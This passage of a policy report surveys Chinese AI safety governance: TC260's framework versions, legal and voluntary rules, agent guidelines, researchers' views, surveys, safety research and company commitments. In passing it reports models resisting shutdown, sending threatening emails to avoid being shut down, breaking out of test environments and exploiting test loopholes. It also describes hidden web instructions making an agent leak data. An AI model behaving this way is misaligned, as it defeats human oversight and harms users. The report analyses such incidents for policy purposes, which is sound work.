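Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, but they found its answer unsatisfying because the drafters only asked for stronger assessment of the flaws that such models pass on. Version 3.0 also acknowledges that these models can lose their safeguards and that updates cannot reach some copies. The same passage begins by criticizing closed models because their makers alone set the safety rules, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users cannot adjust them. These criticisms are fair, and they also suit a country whose leading companies release their models' weights.

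The warning about self-accelerating AI appears in the preface to version 3.0, which says that models have begun to learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. The preface calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control. The argument is familiar from the American debate. The wording commits nobody to anything, but version 1.0 had no equivalent.

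The framework also covers risks that Western lists usually leave out. Version 3.0 accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, and treats this as a safety risk inherent in AI. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the biggest structural change was giving agents and robots their own sections, because software mistakes can now cause physical damage.

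The document has no legal force, but Wen said that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they inspect a company and that customers may trust a company that follows it. The yardstick is still incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's support centre, told CCTV News in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

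### How high a priority is loss of control?

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by priority in a November 2025 report. According to Concordia AI, CAICT's researchers accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape human control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term.

CAICT's 2025 research report on AI safety governance, half of which ChinAI translated, suggests which risks seemed more pressing. Its four authors came from CAICT, the AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The report describes hacking tools that spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025 and took less than five minutes to install. It cites tests in which all fifteen models made up answers more than 10 per cent of the time. As an example of information pollution, it reports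 that one Chinese news platform had blocked over 930,000 low-quality AI-generated items. It also lists "value alignment lapses" among the "unknown risks" of fast-growing capabilities.

Ranking risks by how soon they are likely to occur makes sense for an agency with limited staff, and CAICT could cite real damage from fraud and bad information. But some precautions take years to prepare, so a regulator who waits until loss of control is likely may have no tested means of stopping it.

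The ranking may also be out of date. Ten months later, TC260 cited reports of models that resisted shutdown and broke into outside systems. Such incidents fall well short of a generally intelligent system escaping human control, but they make that risk harder to treat as remote. CAICT itself added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026.

### What the law requires

*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), a talk by a Concordia AI staff member, arranges Chinese policy in layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Nearly all the specific language about catastrophe is at the voluntary end.

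| Document | Force | What it requires on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Nothing specific |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law (2025) | Binding law, but no new duties for companies | Nothing; the state undertakes to improve risk monitoring |
| Rules on AI companions (2026) | Binding | Nothing; they protect users, especially minors |
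| First national standards on generative AI (2025) | Standards that the CAC relies on when it approves models | Very little; they address current harms |
| Emergency-response guidelines for AI (2025) | Guidance | Almost nothing |
| Joint guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Official guidelines | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Names the risks and recommends countermeasures |
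| Scholars' draft AI laws | None | Would make developers monitor and prevent extreme risks |

The generative AI measures are the main rules for chatbots. Besides the security assessment, they require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to respect personal data and intellectual property. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company or institute develops and uses without offering them to the public. This exemption is reasonable for ordinary harms, such as misleading users, because the public cannot use the exempt models. But it also covers the period when a laboratory is training and testing a powerful model internally, which is when many researchers worry most about loss of control.

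The Cybersecurity Law's AI clause commits the state to supporting research, computing infrastructure and data resources, and to strengthening ethics rules and risk monitoring. Officials could later cite it as a basis for stricter rules.

The first national standards on AI security, released in 2025, still dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, as AI Safety in China noted at the time. Later work is broader. In March 2026 TC260 created the AI safety working group that Zhou Bowen chairs, and at its first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260 then published six priorities for the year, which Concordia AI lists: grading AI applications by risk, companies' security capabilities, humanlike companions, agents, safety guardrails, and protecting data and personal information. Guardrails and agents bear on catastrophic risk, but none of the six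 priorities is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control.

Concordia AI found that the guidelines for responding to AI emergencies barely mention frontier risk. This omission is stranger, because an emergency plan is the natural place to settle who would shut down a system that its operators could no longer control, and the Party's leaders had asked for an emergency-response system in April 2025.

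Rules on agents have moved fastest, probably because the public could see the problem. Early in 2026 OpenClaw, an agent that works directly on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry warned about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security issued advice called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", after the program's nickname. TC260 drafted a practical guide and then published a 90-page study of autonomous agents that lists 11 security threats and countermeasures for each. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the study focuses on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and chains of failures. It also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people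 to intervene.

In May the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They come closer to addressing loss of control than any other official text that places expectations on companies. "Operational loss of control" seems to mean an agent that malfunctions at work, deletes the wrong files or spends someone's money. But the remedies, such as being able to notice bad behaviour and stop it, would also be needed for more serious failures. The guidelines carry less weight than a regulation, so how far they change companies' conduct depends on what inspectors ask for.

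A general AI law could give duties about extreme risk a firm legal basis. Two groups of scholars have written drafts, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other around the China University of Political Science and Law. In early 2026 both published proposals that single out extreme risks. The academy's group wants developers of foundation models to monitor and assess the risk of catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures, and to adopt technical safeguards against them. It would apply the same duties to AI agents. The university's group wants emergency procedures, warning mechanisms and rules on who is accountable. Concordia AI thinks the two efforts may be converging because the groups' memberships increasingly overlap.

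The government has not adopted either draft. Its legislative plans in 2025 suggested that it was in no hurry, but in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation. In November officials were reportedly preparing safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment, along with legislation on data, computing power and key applications. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news summary that draws on Bloomberg, gives no date for either. Covering development would matter a great deal, because the 2023 measures mostly apply only once a product reaches the public.

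### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main international proposal on AI, a World AI Cooperation Organization, is more about access to AI than its dangers. Li Qiang proposed it at the 2025 Shanghai conference, and Xi and a vice foreign minister repeated the proposal that autumn with few details. In July 2026, 29 countries signed on as founding members. The organisation is based in Shanghai and aims to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and developing countries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. China's planning agency published an accompanying eight-point plan.

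TC260 also gives the organisation a safety role. In version 3.0 of the framework, it describes the organisation as an authoritative, open platform for coordinating rules and technical standards, and hopes for a broadly agreed global framework soon. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the CAC would keep to its domestic rules and leave the organisation to represent China and its partners abroad, including at the UN. It also expected the organisation to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. If that happens, foreign governments that want to discuss dangerous models with China may end up dealing with an organisation that most members joined to get technology.

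### Growth, content and jobs

Frontier risks are a minority of the risks these documents cover. Version 2.0 of the framework alone lists nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's binding AI rules have been driven mainly by the wish to control politically sensitive content, and less by concerns about privacy, discrimination and employment. They don't expect this to change. The concern with content appears even in technical passages. Version 3.0 warns that attackers can use hidden instructions to bypass a model's safeguards, and the harm it names is that the model will produce illegal information, which in China includes political speech.

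Concern about employment has grown more quickly. Version 1.0 had one vague sentence about changing views of "employment, fertility, and education". A year later, Version 2.0 said that AI was reducing the value of labour and significantly reducing demand for traditional work. The plans reported in November 2026 include monitoring job losses and protecting affected workers. The Party understands the danger of unemployment well because it can cause unrest, and officials can measure it with statistics they already collect.

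The opening principles of version 3.0 put growth ahead of all these risks. They make promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), although the clauses that follow call for effective risk prevention and quick action on threats to human survival. Version 3.0 also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies may try new products under supervision and make mistakes without the usual penalties. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) tries to remove the conflict between growth and safety by describing safety as a core inside the "flywheel" of development. That works for safety measures that make a product more reliable, but it offers little help when the safe choice is to delay a model or keep it private.

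Officials may have to make that choice over open-weight models. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which within a day had overtaken Anthropic's most advanced model on a widely watched coding leaderboard. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that the next day, in the Shanghai speech that also warned about loss of control, Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Open models have spread Chinese technology around the world and won China goodwill. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the release of Kimi K3 and two other strong models that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

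Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* cites a July Reuters report that Beijing was considering restrictions on models with advanced capabilities, possibly including open-weight releases. The Jamestown Foundation thinks officials may choose "tiered governance" (分级管理), with stricter treatment for more dangerous models. Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai have suggested that such a system could sort models by capability and by how widely they could spread, with a permanent centre to assess the risks. China had introduced new AI export controls by late October 2026, but Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases.

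## What do Chinese researchers think about AI risk?

Several of China's most eminent AI scientists have warned publicly that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Other Chinese specialists think the danger is remote, or distrust the motives of the people who define it. There is little good evidence of what ordinary researchers believe, but they now publish three or four times as many papers on the safety of frontier models as they did in early 2024.

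### Warnings of catastrophe

Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, gives the starkest warnings. At WAIC in Shanghai in 2024, he said people now knew how to make a new species "many, many, times more powerful than we are". Without action, he said, "we are going to be eliminated", whether because of the machines' own nature or because of malicious people. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) quote the speech in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* and note that Xi has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter, so his warnings have evidently not made him an outsider. By June 2025, according to Daniel Fu (2025) in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, Yao was citing the case of an AI model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down.

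Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the Beijing principles in 2019, has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He now directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which tests Chinese models.

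Xue Lan is a policy scholar at Tsinghua University and an adviser to the State Council. He and Yao were co-authors of a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Xue also chaired the science ministry's expert committee when it issued its 2021 code of ethics, which calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. On 30 April 2026 he spoke in Washington at a meeting on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened, according to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), a notice from Xue's own institute, I-AIIG.

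*The State of AI Safety in China*, a report from Concordia AI (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), lists three prominent figures who wanted companies to reserve a minimum share of staff or funding for safety: Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who became a dean at Tsinghua; the investor Kai-Fu Lee; and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their figures ranged from 10 to 20 per cent. The joint statements that Zhang Ya-Qin helped to organise with foreign scientists asked for a third. Either number would be a large commitment, and the idea of a minimum had been almost absent from Chinese discussion before these proposals.

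In a speech at WAIC in 2024, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed that AI progress should follow a "45-degree line" on a graph of capability against safety, so that each gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. The host of The Cognitive Revolution found Chinese researchers using the idea widely in 2026, with little dispute that Chinese models fall below the line. The idea works better as a slogan than as a rule, because capability and safety have no common unit and the slope depends on how they are scored. It also doesn't settle whether a developer who falls below the line should stop and wait.

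Some of these warnings were meant for the Party, which suggests that the researchers were not just trying to please foreigners. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who lectured Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote two articles in late 2023 for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Propaganda Department. He warned that artificial general intelligence could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute that is trying to build such a system, spoke about loss of control to delegates of China's top political advisory body. He wants to give the machine a "heart", meaning a value system that matches human norms. Zhou, Ng and Tse also found an article by an engineer on a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The engineer wrote mostly about other threats but called loss of control a possible existential risk.

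People in China clearly discuss AI risk, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Zhou Bowen and two other scientists, calls it "quite silly" to assume otherwise. But the essay covers these three partly because they had been among the most vocal on safety, and most foreign accounts of Chinese opinion select people in the same way. Concordia AI itself described the experts who had agreed on red lines with foreign scholars as a small but influential group.

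### Doubts about the warnings

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues against taking the warnings at face value. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong asks why the threat from AI doesn't unite rival countries if it is really existential. Scientists from these countries meet, agree that AI threatens everyone, and sign a declaration, but their countries carry on competing.

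Dong argues that defining the risk has become part of the competition. The blast and fallout of nuclear weapons can be measured, but nobody can show in the same way whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence, so each party promotes the definition that suits it. Talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics and trustworthiness, where it has regulatory experience to export. Dong applies the same reasoning to China, whose description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance, and to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which emphasise the problems they are best at solving.

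Dong's account explains well why people choose the words they do, but it doesn't show that any of the risks is unreal. A company can profit from a true warning, and Dong accepts that safeguards and technical research are needed however people define the risks. The account of the United States was also out of date when the essay appeared in September 2025. Seven months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris AI summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Nor does existential risk seem to be chiefly an American narrative, since Yao and Zeng warn of it too. Dong recommends giving up on a single global framework and letting different systems of governance compete and learn from each other.

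Another objection is that alarming behaviour in tests has an ordinary explanation. A mathematician and economist who teaches part-time at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology argued in China Daily (2026) that a model responds to a prompt with the sequences of words its training data make likely, and that "AI doomers" mistake a program following its design for a malicious agent. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the model was angry or afraid. It is a weaker reply to the worry about harm, because a model with access to a company's email can do the same damage whether it has intentions or is continuing a pattern from its training data.

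A larger group of Chinese sceptics doubt the technology itself and say little about catastrophe. Daniel Fu's examples include Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, who complained that people take isolated successes out of context and promise too much, and Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the CAC, who said that large models were overhyped and still a long way from being real tools of production. People who think this have little reason to fear that AI will soon escape control, and their view fits the low priority that CAICT's researchers gave that risk in the report Concordia AI summarised. The view has aged badly, because Sun spoke in April 2025 and seventeen months later a framework developed under the CAC's guidance described models breaking out of test environments.

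Researchers can doubt language models and still fear the AI systems that come after them. Zhu Songchun has called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance", and thinks the fashion for large models has crowded out basic research. He still warns about loss of control because he expects general intelligence to arrive by another route.

People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI disagree about how to reduce it. Fu Ying, the former diplomat, shares the worry, but in a February 2025 newspaper article she disputed the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio's warnings about releasing powerful models openly. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Her position favours China's leading developers, as Dong's theory would predict.

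### What the surveys can show

Surveys might show whether other Chinese researchers share the views of the famous ones, but the available surveys are weak. In November 2025, the latest data Daniel Fu could find on Chinese experts' opinions was a March 2023 survey from Chinese Academy of Sciences researchers. Most of the experts in it viewed the development of large language models negatively, which could mean they thought the models were dangerous or merely a poor path for science. The survey also came out before China's first AI chatbot, so many respondents may have changed their minds.

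The best recent survey, the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024), covers students at China's two most prestigious universities. In April 2024, 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University answered its questions. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only 7.5 per cent thought the harms could be greater. About 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI, 61 per cent thought that safe AI required cooperation between China and the United States, and half expected AI to eventually become more intelligent than people.

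The *Survey* post reports that students ranked existential risk third among their worries about AI, behind surveillance and misinformation and ahead of inequality. But when they compared AI with other possible threats to humanity's existence, they put AI last. These results are consistent if students regard extinction as one of the more serious things AI might do but think something else is more likely to cause it. Their ranking of surveillance first is also notable because the state is the main customer for it in China.

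The students were less keen to pause AI development than respondents to two American polls from 2023, which the Jamestown Foundation uses for comparison. In those polls, 51 per cent and about 60 per cent supported a pause. The gap may reflect a difference between countries, but it could also be because the American polls covered the general public a year earlier, while the Chinese one covered young people at elite universities with excellent prospects in a growing industry.

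The general public's views are even less clear. In March 2024 The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, found that 63 per cent of its respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and the pollsters didn't define "loss of control". Zhou, Ng and Tse warned about the quality of the polls, but concluded that the Chinese public seems to think both that AI could cause extinction and that people can control the risk.

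None of these surveys can show what percentage of Chinese AI researchers fear catastrophe. At most, they suggest that educated young people in China are optimistic about AI but still want it regulated.

### A growing body of safety research

Papers are a better guide to what researchers work on. Concordia AI counted an average of six Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety between April and October 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six months. The host of The Cognitive Revolution said the number had reached 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, based on the database on the website for Concordia AI's 2026 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*.

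For the 2024 figure, Concordia AI counted only papers and preprints that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied large models or AI for scientific research. This left out many safety papers on smaller systems, so the count understates Chinese safety research. It also doesn't measure the papers' quality or safety's share of AI research, a field that has been expanding fast. The podcast host asked chatbots for an American comparison and got estimates from 50 to a few hundred papers a month, so we can conclude only that the gap in volume is probably no longer enormous.

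Zhou, Ng and Tse identified 11 groups behind much of the early work. They counted a group if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who are usually the senior scientists, on at least three papers. Most of the groups were at universities in Beijing and Shanghai, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The others included the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Microsoft's research arm in Asia and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers worked in the United States. Eight of the 11 had a senior author with a major research honour, so safety had attracted some strong scientists.

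Government funding was modest. The National Natural Science Foundation offered 3 million yuan, about $400,000, in one of its first calls for research on aligning models with human values, and only two of the call's six topics concerned safety.

The concentration in universities reflects China's shortage of small independent nonprofits. Much of the Western field grew up in such groups, where a few people with an unpopular idea needed to persuade only one rich donor. China's safety researchers are mostly professors with ordinary academic careers, and their culture differs as a result. One researcher who had published a good deal on AI safety told the podcast host that colleagues do not trade estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, and seemed surprised that Americans do. Things may be changing. In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI, which Yao leads, opened an AI safety hub that its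 organisers said had no government or university funding. They named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as their models.

Early Chinese papers dealt most often with alignment, meaning methods for making a model act as people intend. Researchers also worked steadily on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and on watermarks for AI-generated text. Tests were starting to cover more than offensive content. A benchmark from Tianjin University tested for signs of power-seeking, and one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory had more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological weapons, malware and psychological manipulation. Interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model, had the fewest papers, partly because the counting rule left out work on small models, which interpretability researchers often use.

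Chinese interpretability research has since picked up. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, a Chinese paper from March 2026, starts from the premise that current alignment methods neglect the difference between a model's compliant behavior and its internal representations. A model trained to give the right answers in familiar cases may still behave badly in a rare case it wasn't trained for. Researchers in Berkeley have had the same worry for years.

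Two papers on robots reflect a more distinctively Chinese interest. In November 2025 one group reported several ways to make vision-language-action models fail by disturbing their inputs. These models take in camera images and spoken or written instructions and produce a robot's movements. In April 2026 the same group published a defence called STRONG-VLA, which trains the model first to withstand disturbances and then to perform a particular task, instead of combining the two kinds of training. The protection largely survived the second stage, although some attacks still worked.

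A talk given around WAIC in 2026 dealt directly with China's dilemma over open-weight models. Many large models are a "mixture of experts", meaning that they are made up of smaller networks and use only a few of them at a time. The speaker proposed confining hazardous knowledge to particular experts, so that a developer could switch them off or remove them. A company could then publish a model's weights without the part that contains instructions for making a pathogen. The American firm AE Studio and Anthropic published a closely related method the same month. The Chinese work had not been published as a paper by the time of the podcast, so outsiders could not check how cleanly the knowledge separates or how easily a user could train it back in.

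### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most to turn this research into regular testing. It builds its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models built by others. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* notes that safety was not the laboratory's stated focus, although some of its work closely resembled the work of foreign safety institutes. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI had recorded more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutions were publishing tests of frontier risks.

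In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a process for developers to monitor and manage severe risks. They immediately applied it to about 20 Chinese and Western models in an assessment of roughly 100 pages. Its findings were much like those of Western laboratories, according to Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest add that the testers used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's evaluation software, and that earlier Chinese work had paid little attention to strategic deception or weapons of mass destruction. They call the assessment a significant step but judge Chinese testing far less mature than American and British work.

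The shared software matters because when two laboratories test for deception with different tools, their results may differ because of the tools. If both use Inspect and publish their settings, each can repeat the other's experiment. The laboratory has continued in this direction. At WAIC in 2026, Zhou Bowen presented a single testing process that covers a model's abilities, safety and use of tools from development onwards.

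### China's answer to the safety institutes

CnAISDA, the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes, grew out of the same small circle of scientists and policy scholars. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. China took part in the summit and signed its declaration, which promised an "internationally inclusive" research network on frontier AI safety, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* Chinese experts began to want a similar institute.

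The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute surfaced in June 2024, when the American physicist Max Tegmark discussed it with Chinese panellists at the Beijing academy's annual conference and several were enthusiastic. A month later the Third Plenum promised oversight of AI safety, which some took as encouragement. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the institute, and websites appeared purporting to represent one. At the United Nations in September, Zeng Yi showed a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Nothing official followed until February 2025, when CnAISDA debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

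A coalition that included nearly everyone spared the government from choosing a winner. Tsinghua provides the coalition's address and telephone number, and other members include the Beijing academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry with little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that the center may be there to handle administration or to represent industrial development. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhou Bowen are among the coalition's leaders, and Fu Ying has been its main public spokesperson.

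Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, had more than 100 full-time employees and about £50 million a year. Britain and the United States created their institutes as new government bodies that test models themselves, whereas CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Canada, France and India have also built networks out of existing organisations, so the structure alone doesn't indicate a lack of interest. Unlike the French and Indian bodies at their launch, CnAISDA gave catastrophic risk a prominent place. In its founding document, it asks scientists and governments to agree on thresholds that would give early warning when an AI system might pose "catastrophic or existential risks".

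Its relationship with the state is unclear. Fu Ying said the government supported it, and an official of the planning agency later confirmed this, but no ministry has clearly taken charge of it. The name is also diplomatic, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

Singer and colleagues called the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association a significant victory for people who had warned about catastrophic risk for years. They thought the government had backed it mainly to secure China a place in international discussions, and expected its influence to come chiefly from giving its members more standing at home. As a possible sign of this, they cited Xi's request for monitoring and early warning at the Politburo session in April 2025, two months after the launch. The timing suggests a link, but Chinese leaders ask for early-warning systems in many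 fields, and the request could have reached Xi's speech by other routes.

They proposed the July 2025 WAIC as an early test of CnAISDA. According to Concordia AI, CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse of AI. In October, however, the three authors wrote in AI Frontiers that the association had taken little substantive action. They saw more promise in testing by its member institutions.

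In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, who had followed Chinese AI policy since the 2017 plan, says foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute. He says that tests are built in Shanghai, while Xue's and Zeng's institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. This is a plausible way to organise the work, and China governs other strategic technologies similarly. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory develops models that compete with the ones it would examine, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release.

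## What have Chinese AI companies said and promised about risk?

The heads of China's AI companies talk about catastrophic risk much less than scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi do. Those who raise it mostly treat it as a problem for later, or for governments. Until 2026 the companies' promises were general and mostly made jointly, but that autumn Zhipu, Moonshot, ByteDance and DeepSeek each took a specific step. DeepSeek's is the most detailed, but it disappeared from the company's website the day after it was posted.

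### What the leaders have said

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, rarely speaks in public, so outsiders have to judge his views from what his company publishes. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) reports that Liang co-wrote a recent paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". This is thin evidence that he worries about catastrophe, because anyone hoping to sell agents needs customers to trust them. Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, was more forthcoming at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. According to Reuters, Chen warned that AI could take over much of human work within two decades and wanted technology companies to act as society's defenders. This warning was about jobs rather than loss of control.

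A year later, DeepSeek took a broader position in writing. It introduced its December 2026 risk policy by saying that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already have the potential to cause "systemic" consequences, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

Leaders differ most clearly over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better versions of themselves. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in late 2026 that it would require international cooperation to guarantee safety for "not just one country, but for all the world" (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told his company's cloud computing conference in September 2025 that human-level AI was a certainty and only a starting point, and that the final aim was a superintelligence able to improve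 itself. Twelve months later, TC260 called for vigilance about this prospect in its framework.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, also put progress first. In remarks that Reuters reported and Thorbecke discussed in October 2026, he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", although he accepted the need for balance.

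Xu has a point, because a developer can't study a failure that its models are too weak to produce. But that is a better argument for building test models under close supervision than for accelerating generally. Huawei also sells the chips that Chinese companies would use to accelerate. By the time the column appeared, the American firm Frontier Security had reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, so at least one Chinese model could already show the kind of behaviour Xu thought might come later.

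Private conversations are consistent with the public statements. Graylin and colleagues, who attended WAIC in Shanghai in July 2026, report that people at Chinese laboratories generally defined artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike system, and saw it as one long-term goal among several. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as a very good employee will probably worry about mistakes and misuse before a takeover. But these are one group of visitors' impressions from a single week, and three months later ByteDance was recruiting for a safety department.

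### Two collective promises

In a company safety framework, a developer publishes its rules for which risks to test for and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Such frameworks became an international expectation in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, published by the British and South Korean governments, at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them.

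The first five commitments concern the models. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they could adequately reduce it, and to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, they will follow a procedure they set out in advance. In the extreme case, they will not develop or deploy the model at all. The fifth commitment is to keep improving their ability to do these things.

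The other three concern the company's conduct. It must assign people and money to the work, publish how it is keeping the commitments, and explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments and academics play in assessing risk. A large exception allows it to withhold information from the public that would increase risk or reveal too much of commercial value, though it should still share more detail with trusted bodies, including its home government.

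The signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twelve companies published one after Seoul, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). Zhipu missed the deadline, as did several foreign signatories. Zhipu faced no penalty because the commitments are voluntary.

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which had drafted a self-discipline pledge in 2019, published its own safety commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Four of the document's six parts cover the same ground as the Seoul text, and the other two are about protecting data and securing computing infrastructure.

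| Subject | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Alliance commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training; take outside evaluations into account | Test models for safety, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risk in advance; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | None |
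| Safety teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Set up a safety team or structure and a system for managing risk |
| Transparency | Publish a framework and explain how outsiders take part | Disclose safety practices and make models more transparent |
| Research | Keep improving methods of assessing and reducing risk | Carry out research on frontier safety |

Scott Singer analysed the alliance's text for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) and concluded that Chinese companies' promises were becoming more like those of Western companies. He pointed out that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1, so a Chinese pledge mattered more than it would have a year earlier.

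The alliance's commitments and the Seoul text converge on testing, teams and transparency, but not on thresholds, which are the part most likely to cost a company money. A developer could test a model, find something alarming, disclose that it tests its models and release the model anyway without breaking the alliance's commitments. Under the Seoul text, it would at least have to explain why the result was below its own threshold. But because developers choose their own thresholds, a company could satisfy both by setting a lenient one.

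Companies that signed the two texts also face different pressures. The Seoul signatories answered to foreign governments and the press. The alliance works closely with CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, and Chinese companies have obvious reasons to stay on good terms with the ministry. Those ties may make signing less voluntary than it looks, but they also give someone in China the standing to ask whether a company has kept its commitments.

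### DeepSeek's rules for publishing a model

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk management policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, large-scale harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek had routinely released its models' weights, and in the summary it explained for the first time when it would withhold them.

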